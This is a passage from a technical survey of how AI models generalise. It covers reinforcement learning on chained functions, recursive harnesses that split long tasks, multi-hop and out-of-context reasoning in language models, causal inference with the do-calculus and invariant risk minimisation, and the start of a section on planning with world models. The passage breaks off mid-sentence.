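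Chain length may explain the conflict. Suppose a model passes a result correctly from one part to the next 10% of the time. A two-part chain has one such handover, so in eight attempts the model has a 57% chance of at least one success to learn from. A five-part chain has four handovers, so the chance of success falls to 0.01% per attempt, or about 0.08% in eight attempts, and RL has almost nothing to reinforce. Starting with pairs, as Yuan and colleagues did, would avoid this problem. Alternatively, one starting model may have seen more chained functions in its earlier training, for example in computer code. The published comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

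The type of reward seems to matter less. Fu and Liu got similar results whether they rewarded only exactly correct answers or also gave partial credit for the right parts and structure.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of how imitation and RL complement each other. In this account, worked solutions show a model every operation, but only in its usual context, so the model does not learn to separate the operation from that context. During RL, the model tries variations, and the rewards favour those that keep the essential part. In experiments with string functions, models did best on new combinations when the worked solutions covered every operation and the RL that followed used combinations missing from those solutions. Removing an operation from RL entirely hurt performance, which recovered when the model practised the operation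 in combinations but not when it practised the operation separately.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested whether RL only makes models more reliable at things they could already do occasionally, using a transformer whose pretraining data they knew completely. After RL with a reward for correct final answers only, it solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. The theorem still holds because the pretrained model's success rate was not zero, but a skill that a model almost never shows is of little use. The combined evidence suggests that RL can extend simple combinations to longer ones if the model sometimes succeeds at the start. It gives no comparable support for the idea that RL on separate skills will teach a model to combine them, or that RL will lead to a new strategy. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer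 and brief training, so they do not establish limits for the largest systems of late 2026.

### Splitting a problem into familiar pieces

A system can break long problems into short ones instead of making the model better at long ones. The large language model that solved nearly all of SCAN in 2022 worked this way. A harness outside the network can also do the splitting, by selecting the model's input for each call.

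Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained a model to split up tasks itself. In a conventional agent, everything the model reads and does accumulates in one prompt, which eventually becomes unlike anything the model was trained on. Their recursive harness keeps the input in a separate programming environment. A main call to the model receives the question and writes code that can send pieces of the input to fresh calls. The aim is for every call to receive a familiar kind of prompt, even when the whole task is new. They call this property "locally in-distribution".

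One of their tasks comes from OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long inputs. The input is a long list of short questions, and the model has to sort them into categories, such as questions about people, places or numbers, and answer something about the totals. A successful run works roughly like this:

- The harness stores the list as a variable, and the main call prints a few lines to see the format.
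- The main call writes a loop that cuts the list into short batches and sends each one to a fresh call, with instructions to label every line.
- Each fresh call returns its labels to the program. The main call does not need to read them.
- Ordinary code counts the labels, and the main call uses the totals to answer the question.

The model was trained on lists of 32,000 word fragments and tested on lists of 256,000. It labelled the longer lists about as accurately as the training lists. The longer lists made the loop run about eight times as often, but the code stayed almost the same and each batch was just as short. Training adjusted only the main call's behaviour, because the model could already label short batches.

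Across six tasks, as the model with the recursive harness improved on short training inputs, it also improved on test inputs 2 to 64 times longer. The same model without a harness often did better on the short training tasks, but its gains did not carry over to longer inputs in the same way. The harness's strategy also transferred to new subject matter, since training on the question categories made the system better at detecting spam in inputs four times as long.

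Errors still add up when a long problem is split into smaller ones. If a model labels 1,000 lines and each label is right 99% of the time, about ten labels will be wrong. That usually won't change which category is most common, but it may change an exact count. A wrong label in one batch doesn't affect the next batch, because it isn't included in the next prompt, whereas a wrong result in a chain of calculations carries through to every later step.

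A harness can learn shortcuts too. Zhang and colleagues also trained Pi, a more conventional coding agent that can call helpers. On short inputs, it learned shortcuts such as reading fixed portions of the data or writing out long lists by hand, which stopped working on longer inputs. Pi generalised well on tasks that a short program could solve completely, such as following links in a graph.

The learned strategies were also less general than the length results suggest. On eight harder benchmarks, the smaller of two models averaged 22.6 without any harness and 15.3 with the recursive harness before training. Practice on the short tasks raised its score with the harness to 22.3, about level with its score without one. The model had learned to delegate less, making fresh calls in 36% of its runs instead of 50%. The harness alone raised the larger model's average from 30.5 to 46.1, but practice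 on the short tasks added only 2.4 points.

Training aimed at the benchmarks raised the larger model's average to 58.5. For each benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples, worked out a suitable strategy for splitting the task, and built artificial practice tasks that needed the same strategy. The practice material did not overlap with the test material, so the trained model had to apply the strategy to new content. But it did not have to discover the strategy, because Claude had already chosen one for that benchmark.

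Zhang and colleagues also tested the trained system in a situation much like that of Tong's route-finder. They took 87 tasks that it solved 97.5% of the time and joined them in random chains of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. If success on each task were independent, the system would finish about 90% of the chains (0.975⁴), but it finished 55%. Although the 90% estimate is somewhat too high, because the system will have solved some of the selected tasks partly by luck, this is unlikely to explain the whole gap. By default, the system worked through all four tasks in one growing history. When given a hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it finished 47%. After training on examples of such handovers, it finished 78%.

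Unlike these chains, the long routes had no marked boundaries. Tong's test split them at a junction on the correct route, but someone still looking for the route would not know which junction to use. A harness that splits the journey at the wrong junction can solve both parts perfectly and still return a route that is too long.

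## Can a model infer facts that its training data never stated?

A harness that splits a problem into steps writes down each partial answer before using it, but a model that has to answer at once must combine the facts internally. Suppose a user asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and wants only the answer, with no working. Many web pages give Swift's birth year, 1989, and many others name that year's laureate, Camilo José Cela, but hardly any will connect the two. The model has to recall the year and use it to find the laureate before it writes its first word.

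This is out-of-context reasoning, in which a model reaches a conclusion from facts learned in training, with neither the facts nor the reasoning steps written in the prompt. The Nobel question calls for deduction, because the answer follows from the two facts. A model might also use induction to work out a general fact from many scattered observations, or abduction to find the stored fact that best explains what it sees in the prompt. A body of text implies far more than it states, so a model that did all three reliably would know many things that nobody had written down.

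### Facts that work in one direction

A language model can fail at a deduction as simple as reversing a fact. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned language models (trained them further) on a small set of invented statements, such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then failed to answer who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse, and it affected real facts too. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

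The likely cause is that training on the sentence about Hawthorne makes the title more probable after the name, but need not make the name more probable after the title. Models can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the prompt, because attention gives them access to both ends. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that researchers have found the curse in models pretrained on natural or synthetic text as well as in fine-tuned models, so it is not just a side effect of fine-tuning. Developers can avoid it by including each fact in both orders in the training data. The web already states the most famous facts in both orders, which makes the curse hard to see in everyday use.

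### Joining two facts

Tests with real facts are hard to interpret because the combined answer may have appeared in the model's training data. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without written steps. They tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 chains.

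The models recalled the individual facts. They did well on the combined questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they didn't.

The order of a network's layers may contribute to this failure, but it does not seem to fully explain it. A transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, so if Hay's birthplace is stored in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, the model identifies Russ's spouse too late to look up the city. But if facts were stored in random layers, about half the chains would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%. When Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to learn the first fact of each chain in its lower layers and the second in higher ones, accuracy stayed at chance.

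The model could answer some combined questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. It also had some success when the first fact was invented but the second was real. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, Llama could sometimes say who created that person's favourite language. It recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and got about 20% of the combined questions right. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have got about 65% right, so it made the connection in roughly three of every ten cases where it could recall both.

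### Why knowing both facts is not enough

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits this uneven pattern. They trained a small eight-layer transformer on invented facts, and on two-step questions built from only some of those facts. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had been used in a two-step question during training, even if the first fact had not. It always failed when the second fact had appeared only on its own, although it could recall that fact perfectly. Ye and colleagues (2025), whose test design they adopted, had already described the successful part of this development. In their account, a model first memorises, then handles new combinations of practised facts, and then handles combinations that include unpractised ones.

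In the trained network, the lower layers find the intermediate answer, such as Hay, by about layer five, and the upper layers then have to look up Hay's birthplace. But when the model learns "Hay was born in Showing" as a single fact, the lower layers do the whole lookup and the upper layers only turn the result into a word, so the upper layers are never trained to look up that fact.

Two repairs support this account. The first was extra training that gave the upper layers the single facts in the network's internal code. This greatly improved performance on the failing cases, even though the model saw no new two-step questions. The second repair made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four and passed the input through twice, so that every fact the network learns is available on both passes. This "looped" network generalised on all the test sets.

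The same account may explain why Llama could combine an invented first fact with a real second fact. Its pretraining text probably mentioned the creator of Scala in many indirect ways, so its upper layers may have been trained to use that fact. Nobody has checked this in Llama, and Balesni and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Learning to combine facts also takes a lot of training. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two, three and four facts. The training data needed grew exponentially with the length of the chain, and the number of layers needed grew in proportion to it. Larger models trained on ordinary text don't learn the skill quickly either. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) gave models three people's birth years in the prompt, followed by statements such as "Bob was born in the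 same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's year. The prompt contained both facts needed, so the models didn't have to recall anything. Models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion word fragments, were right at most about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Adding 500 fragments of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

### What current models can do without writing

Results for larger models depend heavily on the type of fact. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined the facts 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

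Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions by chaining unrelated real facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

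For the two newer models, the prompt also included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Without these numbers, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its figures are less certain than the others because users cannot turn its reasoning off. Greenblatt marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, and estimated a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

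On chains of four facts, every model was at or near chance. This drop is sharper than compounding errors would produce. If Gemini made each connection 60% of the time, it would complete two connections 36% of the time, close to its actual 34%, and three connections 22% of the time. One plausible reason for the drop is that the models have a fixed number of layers, and each lookup uses some of them.

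Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every question that took two or three lookups and more than 75% of those that took four. It did worse than Opus 4 when it had to work from memory.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since far exceeded these results. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani wrote 24 questions and ran each at least 20 times, instructing the model to answer immediately. One group of questions started from a capital city whose airport is named after an inventor, and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. These questions differed in how directly they identified the capital.

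| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The last capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The last capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with "the birth city of Albert Einstein" for Ulm | 20% | 0% |

Astra can surely state where Einstein was born, but its success rate fell by two thirds when a question also required that fact. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test was informal, and Astra may have skipped steps in some questions. But Subramani made up many of the questions, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

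The gain also appears in broader tests. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models by how long a person would take to solve the problems that the models can solve without written reasoning. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, GPT-5.5 solved half of the problems that take a person about three minutes, and the equivalent time for Astra is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of very long problems to get a usable curve and assumed that Astra would fail them all. On a test of chained lookups with up to ten steps, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%.

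Subramani assumes Astra is a looped transformer and suggests that looping explains much of the gain, because it gives a model several chances to retrieve a fact, as in the small network that passed its input through the same layers twice. But Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* makes clear that Astra's architecture is still only rumoured. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the gain to the model being more intelligent, which does not identify a mechanism.

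### Naming a city from its distances

Induction draws on many training examples at once. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the distances between known cities and a city with a code name, such as "City 12345". No example gave the city's real name. One distance leaves a circle of possible places, two usually leave two points, and a third distance shows which is correct. For example, if City 12345 is about 340 km from London, 1,050 km from Madrid and 880 km from Berlin, it is Paris.

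The fine-tuned model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without being given distances in the prompt or writing out its reasoning. In related experiments, models trained only on single coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write down its definition. Treutlein and colleagues found that the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the structure to be inferred was complicated.

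In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, by attaching a small set of extra weights to a single layer. These weights could have responded differently to every input, but they pushed the layer's output in almost exactly the same direction each time, even on an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. This is simpler than collecting the distances and doing geometry when someone asks for the name, which is what the model may appear to do.

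Such a fixed push is called a steering vector. Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors directly, without the extra weights, and on the city and function tasks these worked at least as well as fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the model already has an internal representation of, say, Tokyo, connected to everything it knows about the place. Training searches for a push that makes the model predict the right distances for the code name, and a push towards "Tokyo" makes all those predictions right at once. The model then also answers questions about the city's country or language correctly, because it handles them as it would for Tokyo.

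On this account, much of the inference happens during training and selects a concept the model already has. A model could identify a known city this way, but would presumably struggle to identify a place that no text describes. But the account is incomplete. The trained vectors differed between runs and bore little resemblance to the difference between the model's activations for the code name and for the real name. The city results were also weak. Gemma almost never named the city when all its layers were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning one middle layer had some success, probably because it left less capacity to memorise the individual distances.

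### Recognising a description from examples

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested whether a model can explain evidence in its prompt using facts it learned in training. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three fictional chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the chatbots' replies. The researchers then put such replies in the prompt, as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

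GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies and at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, so the German text strengthened an existing preference. It did not reliably identify the other two chatbots, and vowel-heavy replies even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini showed no sign of abduction for any of the three. Imran and colleagues think this is because it is smaller, but the larger model's one success in three is too little evidence to establish that abduction improves with size.

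A second experiment gives more support, because training on a description of a behaviour made that behaviour easier to learn. The researchers trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which a growing share of words began with vowels. The version that had already been trained on the chatbot descriptions reached 50% after four rounds, while a version that had not needed all seven.

Imran and colleagues propose two mechanisms. The model may reason in two steps, from the replies to a description ("answers in German") and then from the description to a name. Or training may have linked the name and the description so closely that anything that activates one activates the other. A question such as "Which chatbot would *not* have written this?" could help distinguish the two mechanisms, because association alone would bring up the wrong name.

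### When association goes wrong

If models infer unstated facts largely by association, they should reach false conclusions as easily as true ones. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that they do. They fine-tuned five models on facts about fictional people. The training data gave everyone's city, but the language of only one person in five. For example, the models learned that some Parisians spoke French and had to infer the language of the others. In other versions, the researchers paired cities with the wrong languages, or paired unrelated facts, such as a person's country and programming language.

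The table shows the average rank, among ten candidates, of the answer that fits the training pattern. A rank of 0 means the model put that answer first.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
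| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.63 |

A random order would give an average of 4.5, or 2 if the model put the five answers of the right kind first but in random order. Gemma extended the arbitrary patterns almost as readily as the real one, and OLMo did so for two of the three. Qwen did no better than chance for wrong languages, perhaps because it already associated those cities with the correct languages. The models therefore all tend to extend associations, but what they learned earlier can limit this.

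Huang and colleagues trace the tendency to an inductive bias. They study a network with a single attention layer, which links people to answers through the product of two weight matrices. Many settings of these weights fit the training data. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step, tends towards the setting whose product has the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is low when a few shared patterns account for the whole matrix. One pattern that links Paris to French for everybody has a smaller nuclear norm than a separate entry for each person, whether or not the link makes causal sense. When the researchers replaced the two matrices with a single one, the network could represent the same solutions but no longer made the inference.

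The paper calls these false conclusions "hallucination", which is a little unfair. In the training data, people from the same country always share a programming language whenever one is given, so extending the pattern is a reasonable induction. It fails because the pattern is a coincidence, and ordinary text contains many coincidences.

### Writing the steps out

For deductions from stored facts, writing out the steps is still much safer than answering immediately. When allowed to reason, Opus 4.5 got 96.8% of Greenblatt's chains right, including those of four facts. Writing down each intermediate answer lets the model look up every fact in the ordinary way and lets a reader check each one. A reader cannot tell from an immediate answer whether the model joined two facts, remembered the combination or guessed. However, Balesni and colleagues note that written steps do not always reflect how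 the model reached its answer, so they can also mislead.

Writing out the reasoning helps less with the other weaknesses. A model that cannot recall a composer from the title of a piece cannot write the first step unless it reaches the name some other way. A model that has learned a false association, such as that people in Paris program in Java, may write it down as a premise and reason correctly from it to a wrong conclusion about a new Parisian. A reader can at least see the written premise and reject it, but only if they know why two facts go together. Living in Paris gives people a reason to learn French but not to choose Java.

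## Can knowledge of causes predict the effect of an untried action?

Moving to Paris will probably improve someone's French but not their Java programming, even if a model has learned to associate both skills with the city. Predicting the effect of an action requires knowing what causes what, and that knowledge can apply to actions nobody has tried.

### Observing and intervening

Suppose a city has 1,000 sick people, 800 young and 200 old, who decide for themselves whether to take a drug.

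| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80 | 72 (90%) | 720 | 432 (60%) |
| Old | 180 | 54 (30%) | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| All | 260 | 126 (48%) | 740 | 436 (59%) |

The drug raises the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points in the young and 10 in the old. Yet people who took it recovered less often than those who did not, because most of those who took it were old. Age is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

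A model given only who took the drug can at best predict a 48% chance of recovery for those who did. That prediction is right for people who choose the drug, but it would be wrong if the city gave the drug to everyone, because 90% of the young and 30% of the old would then recover, which is 78% of the population.

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. In this one, arrows run from age to the drug, from age to recovery, and from the drug to recovery. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y among cases where x happened, and P(y | do(x)) for its probability when someone makes x happen. The do operation deletes the arrows into x, because age no longer influences who takes the drug, and leaves every other mechanism alone. With z for age,

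P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, z)·P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z)·P(z)

The two sums differ only in their weights. Of the people who took the drug, 31% are young, compared with 80% of the city.

A model that also knows everyone's age could calculate the second sum, but the data do not show that this is the right calculation. If z were a side effect of the drug instead of the patient's age, the sum could give a wrong answer, and different causal graphs can produce identical data. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a general theorem that observational data almost never determine all the causal relations between a set of variables, no matter how much data there is.

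Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out the three rules of the do-calculus, which use a causal graph to systematically turn questions about actions into questions that can be answered from observations. The first rule adds or drops an observation, the second exchanges an action for an observation, and the third adds or drops an action. Each applies only when the graph implies a particular independence between variables. If no sequence of these steps removes every action from the question, it cannot be answered from observations without further assumptions, such as that effects are linear.

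### From one population to another

A randomised trial avoids confounding because chance decides who gets the drug. But it measures the effect in one place, and doctors want to use the result elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim call a result transportable if it can be worked out for a new population from the original trial plus observations of the new population. In their example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want the effect in New York, where people are older. Marking New York's probabilities with an asterisk,

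P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z)·P*(z)

The trial supplies the first factor and a census of ages supplies the second. The drug's effect is the formula's result with the drug minus its result without it. If the effect is 0.30 in the young and 0.10 in the old, and 80% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26. Nobody has run a trial in New York, but if 20% of people there are young, the average effect is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14.

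The step is valid only if the drug has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities. Suppose many old New Yorkers take another medicine that interacts badly with the drug, so that the drug's effect on old people there is −0.05. The true average is then 0.02, but the formula still gives 0.14, and nobody could detect the error from the census.

The choice of z matters too. Suppose nobody recorded ages, and the researchers use fluency in English instead. In Los Angeles only the old are fluent, so the effect among fluent people is 0.10. In this version, New Yorkers are no older than people in Los Angeles, but all of them learn English young. Reweighting by fluency gives an effect of 0.10 for New York, although the true effect is 0.26, the same as in Los Angeles. Researchers cannot tell from data on fluency whether New York is like this or full of old people. Pearl and Bareinboim therefore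 ask researchers to mark on the graph every mechanism that may differ between the populations. Researchers can then use the do-calculus to find out whether a valid formula exists and what it is.

### What would have happened otherwise

Transport formulas predict averages, whereas a counterfactual question concerns one case that has already happened, such as whether a patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) illustrates counterfactual reasoning with short computer programs. One takes a number x and draws a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. If x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x.

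Suppose the program received 20 and returned 23. What would it have returned if x had been 10?

1. Infer the background conditions (abduction): only r = 3 gives 23.
2. Change the action (intervention): set x to 10 and keep r at 3.
3. Predict: the program would have returned 3 − 10 = −7.

Running the program again with x = 10 would draw a new r and could return anything from −8 to −2. The answer also depends on knowing the program. Doctors rarely know the mechanism this well for a patient, and several background conditions may fit what they observed.

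### Learning causes from several environments

All these methods need someone to supply a causal graph. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to get some of the same benefit from data alone. It assumes that causes keep the same relation to the answer in every environment, while accidental correlations vary. IRM was one of the training methods that did no better than ordinary training in the DomainBed comparison.

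Suppose a model is trained to recognise cows in photographs from two regions. The animal's shape gives the right answer 75% of the time in both regions, while the background gives it 90% of the time in the first region and 80% in the second. Ordinary training favours the background because it is right more often. But in a third region, where most cows stand on beaches, the background might be right only 10% of the time.

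IRM looks for a model Φ that minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The second term measures whether multiplying the model's outputs by some number w would reduce the loss in that environment. A model that goes by the background should be more confident in the first region than in the second, so no single scale suits both, and it pays a penalty. A model that goes by shape can avoid the penalty. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses, the method depends on the accidental correlations varying between the training environments. If the background were right 90% of the time in both regions, IRM would have no reason to reject it.

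Variation is not always enough. Suppose there is a second accidental clue, the brightness of the photograph, which is right 80% of the time in the first region and 90% in the second. If the two clues err independently, then in both regions they are both right 72% of the time, both wrong 2% of the time, and in disagreement 26% of the time. Because these rates are the same in both regions, a model that adds the clues together incurs no penalty, and it is right 85% of the time if it guesses when they disagree. IRM would select this model over one that uses shape alone, and the model would fail on the beach.

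*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that this is a general problem. For linear models, IRM is safe only if there are more training environments than accidental features. Photographs have many accidental features, and few data sets come from more than a handful of environments. With non-linear models, IRM can fail whenever the new data differ enough from the training data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a simple case in which more than one predictor is invariant and IRM chooses one that generalises worse.

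### Why a robust agent must know causes

Richens and Everitt prove that a system cannot cope with sufficiently varied new environments without learning causes, whatever other inductive bias it has. They measure a system by its regret, the difference between the average payoff it gets and the best it could have got. If its regret stays small under a large enough set of changes to the environment, its behaviour contains an approximate causal model of that environment, or an exact one if the regret is zero.

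The proof works out causal relationships from an agent's choices. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient will recover, and bets well under any change that someone describes to it. It is told that with probability q something will prevent recovery, and that otherwise the patient will get the drug. If 78% of patients recover when given the drug, the chance of recovery is (1 − q) × 0.78. The best bet switches from "recovers" to "does not" when this falls to one half, at a q of about 0.36. Someone who sees only the bets can then calculate P(recovery | do(drug)) as 0.5/(1 − 0.36), or about 0.78. Richens and Everitt show that enough of these switching points reveal the whole causal graph and its probabilities, including for variables that the agent cannot observe.

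Several conditions apply:

- The changes must include interventions on every variable that influences the payoff, and random mixtures of them.
- The agent's decision must not itself alter the environment. Bets and diagnoses qualify, but driving a car does not. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and a later theorem covers agents that pursue many goals over several steps.
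- The best decision must depend on the environment, and the theorem allows rare exceptions in which effects cancel exactly.

When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

The theorem has little bearing on a system that has only performed well at a few new hospitals, because the first condition is so demanding. It also concerns information that someone could extract from behaviour, so it does not show that a network stores anything like a graph. Its practical implication is that no training method can guarantee good decisions under all these changes if the training data do not determine the causal relations.

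### New arrangements of objects

An ordinary causal graph has a fixed list of variables, but traffic scenes differ in how many cars, pedestrians and signals they contain. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026) uses the same mechanism for every object of a given type. For example, every car follows the same braking rule, which depends on the signals that control that car and the pedestrians in its path.

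They first prove that data from some scenes cannot determine what will happen in a new arrangement, even if nobody intervenes. Suppose the true rule is that a car brakes if any of its signals shows "walk" or any pedestrian is crossing, with exceptions 20% of the time. A rival rule replaces "any of its signals" with "an odd number of its signals". Both rules give the same predictions for every car with at most one signal. But if a car has two signals, both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, it brakes 80% of the time under the true rule and 20% under the rival.

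Knowledge of the causal graph can close this gap in two ways. If the training scenes include a car with the same number of signals and pedestrians, its behaviour carries over, provided that no hidden common cause interferes. If the graph specifies that only the presence of at least one "walk" signal matters, cars with one signal are informative about cars with two. As with the workshop's price list, a known rule for combining causes makes up for the missing examples.

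Ejaz and Bareinboim built neural networks on this plan and used them to estimate how likely a car would be to brake if someone made all the pedestrians in its path cross. The networks did well on cars with no more neighbouring objects than those in training. Networks trained on cars with at most one signal failed on a car with two, but did well once a second kind of scene was added to their training. These experiments were simulations, and the networks received the correct causal graph in advance.

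### Do language models reason about causes?

A language model's training text contains many causal claims, though nobody gives the model a causal graph of the world. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that models mainly reuse these claims and struggle to work out new ones. Reuse can still help with new data. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) combines a model's judgements with statistical evidence, and most of the model's causal information seemed to come from the ordinary meanings of variable names such as "rainfall" and "runoff".

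CLadder, a popular test, gives a model a causal graph and some probabilities and asks a yes-or-no question about an effect. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) deleted the graph and the background conditions, which makes formal causal reasoning impossible. The accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A random forest, a simple classifier with no understanding of language, scored 87% using superficial features of the questions. Comparing the first two probabilities was enough to answer many of them. These results discredit the test more than the models, since a model that can reason about causes may also take a shortcut when one works.

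In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced words such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂. On CLadder's questions about interventions, the average accuracy of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to chance, and that of nine larger ones fell by about as much. The models seem to have relied on familiar claims, but the larger ones had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The drops were greater on two tests of everyday causation, but these are weaker evidence because a person could not answer many of those questions without the nouns either.

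Better evidence comes from problems invented for the test. When Vashishtha and colleagues hid r in their programs, strong models such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate than when r was shown. They then trained a model with 7 billion weights on programs with if-else branches, either by imitating a stronger model's reasoning or by RL. The table shows how often its answers were completely right.

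| | If-else branches | Several hidden numbers | While loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 17.9% | 3.3% |
| Imitation | 59.0% | 23.3% | 2.1% |
| RL | 67.8% | 36.3% | 8.1% |

RL also improved the model's answers to word problems with a hidden quantity, but imitation did not. On loops, the transfer was small, and the RL model often followed the right three steps but then made calculation errors.

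*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets models run experiments. Each problem has a newly generated set of causal equations linking the properties of imaginary crystals, so models can't rely on recall. The model sees earlier measurements, can adjust one crystal, and must predict the frequency of another. It must also state which properties cause which. Yang and colleagues score the resulting causal graph from 0 to 1, deducting points for missing and invented links.

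When GPT-5.2 could only observe a system of six variables, it predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its graphs scored 0.47. When it could also experiment, its predictions were right 80% of the time and its graphs scored 0.80. A model can make good predictions and still produce bad graphs because the frequency depends on only some of the equations. If it has learned just those, it can predict the frequency correctly but still be wrong about how heating a crystal would change its other properties.

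Models also stopped too early, typically leaving about half of their permitted experiments unused. In failed runs, the final hypothesis contradicted measurements the model had already made. Telling GPT-5-mini to check its hypothesis against those measurements before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%.

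## How does planning with a learned world model predict outcomes never experienced?

A world model predicts what an environment will do next, given its current state and an action. If these predictions are correct, a planner can chain them to work out what a sequence of actions will do, even if nobody has tried that sequence. Model-based planning uses such predictions to choose what to do. The model may be a table, a neural network or, in some agents that play the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a computer program. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that people also use the term for models that predict events without taking actions as input. A planner cannot use those directly, because it has to compare the results of different actions.

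### A route nobody has walked

Suppose an agent has moved from A to B, from B to C and from C to D on separate occasions, but has never made the whole journey. Someone now puts a reward of 1 at D and tells the agent. A planner then works like this:

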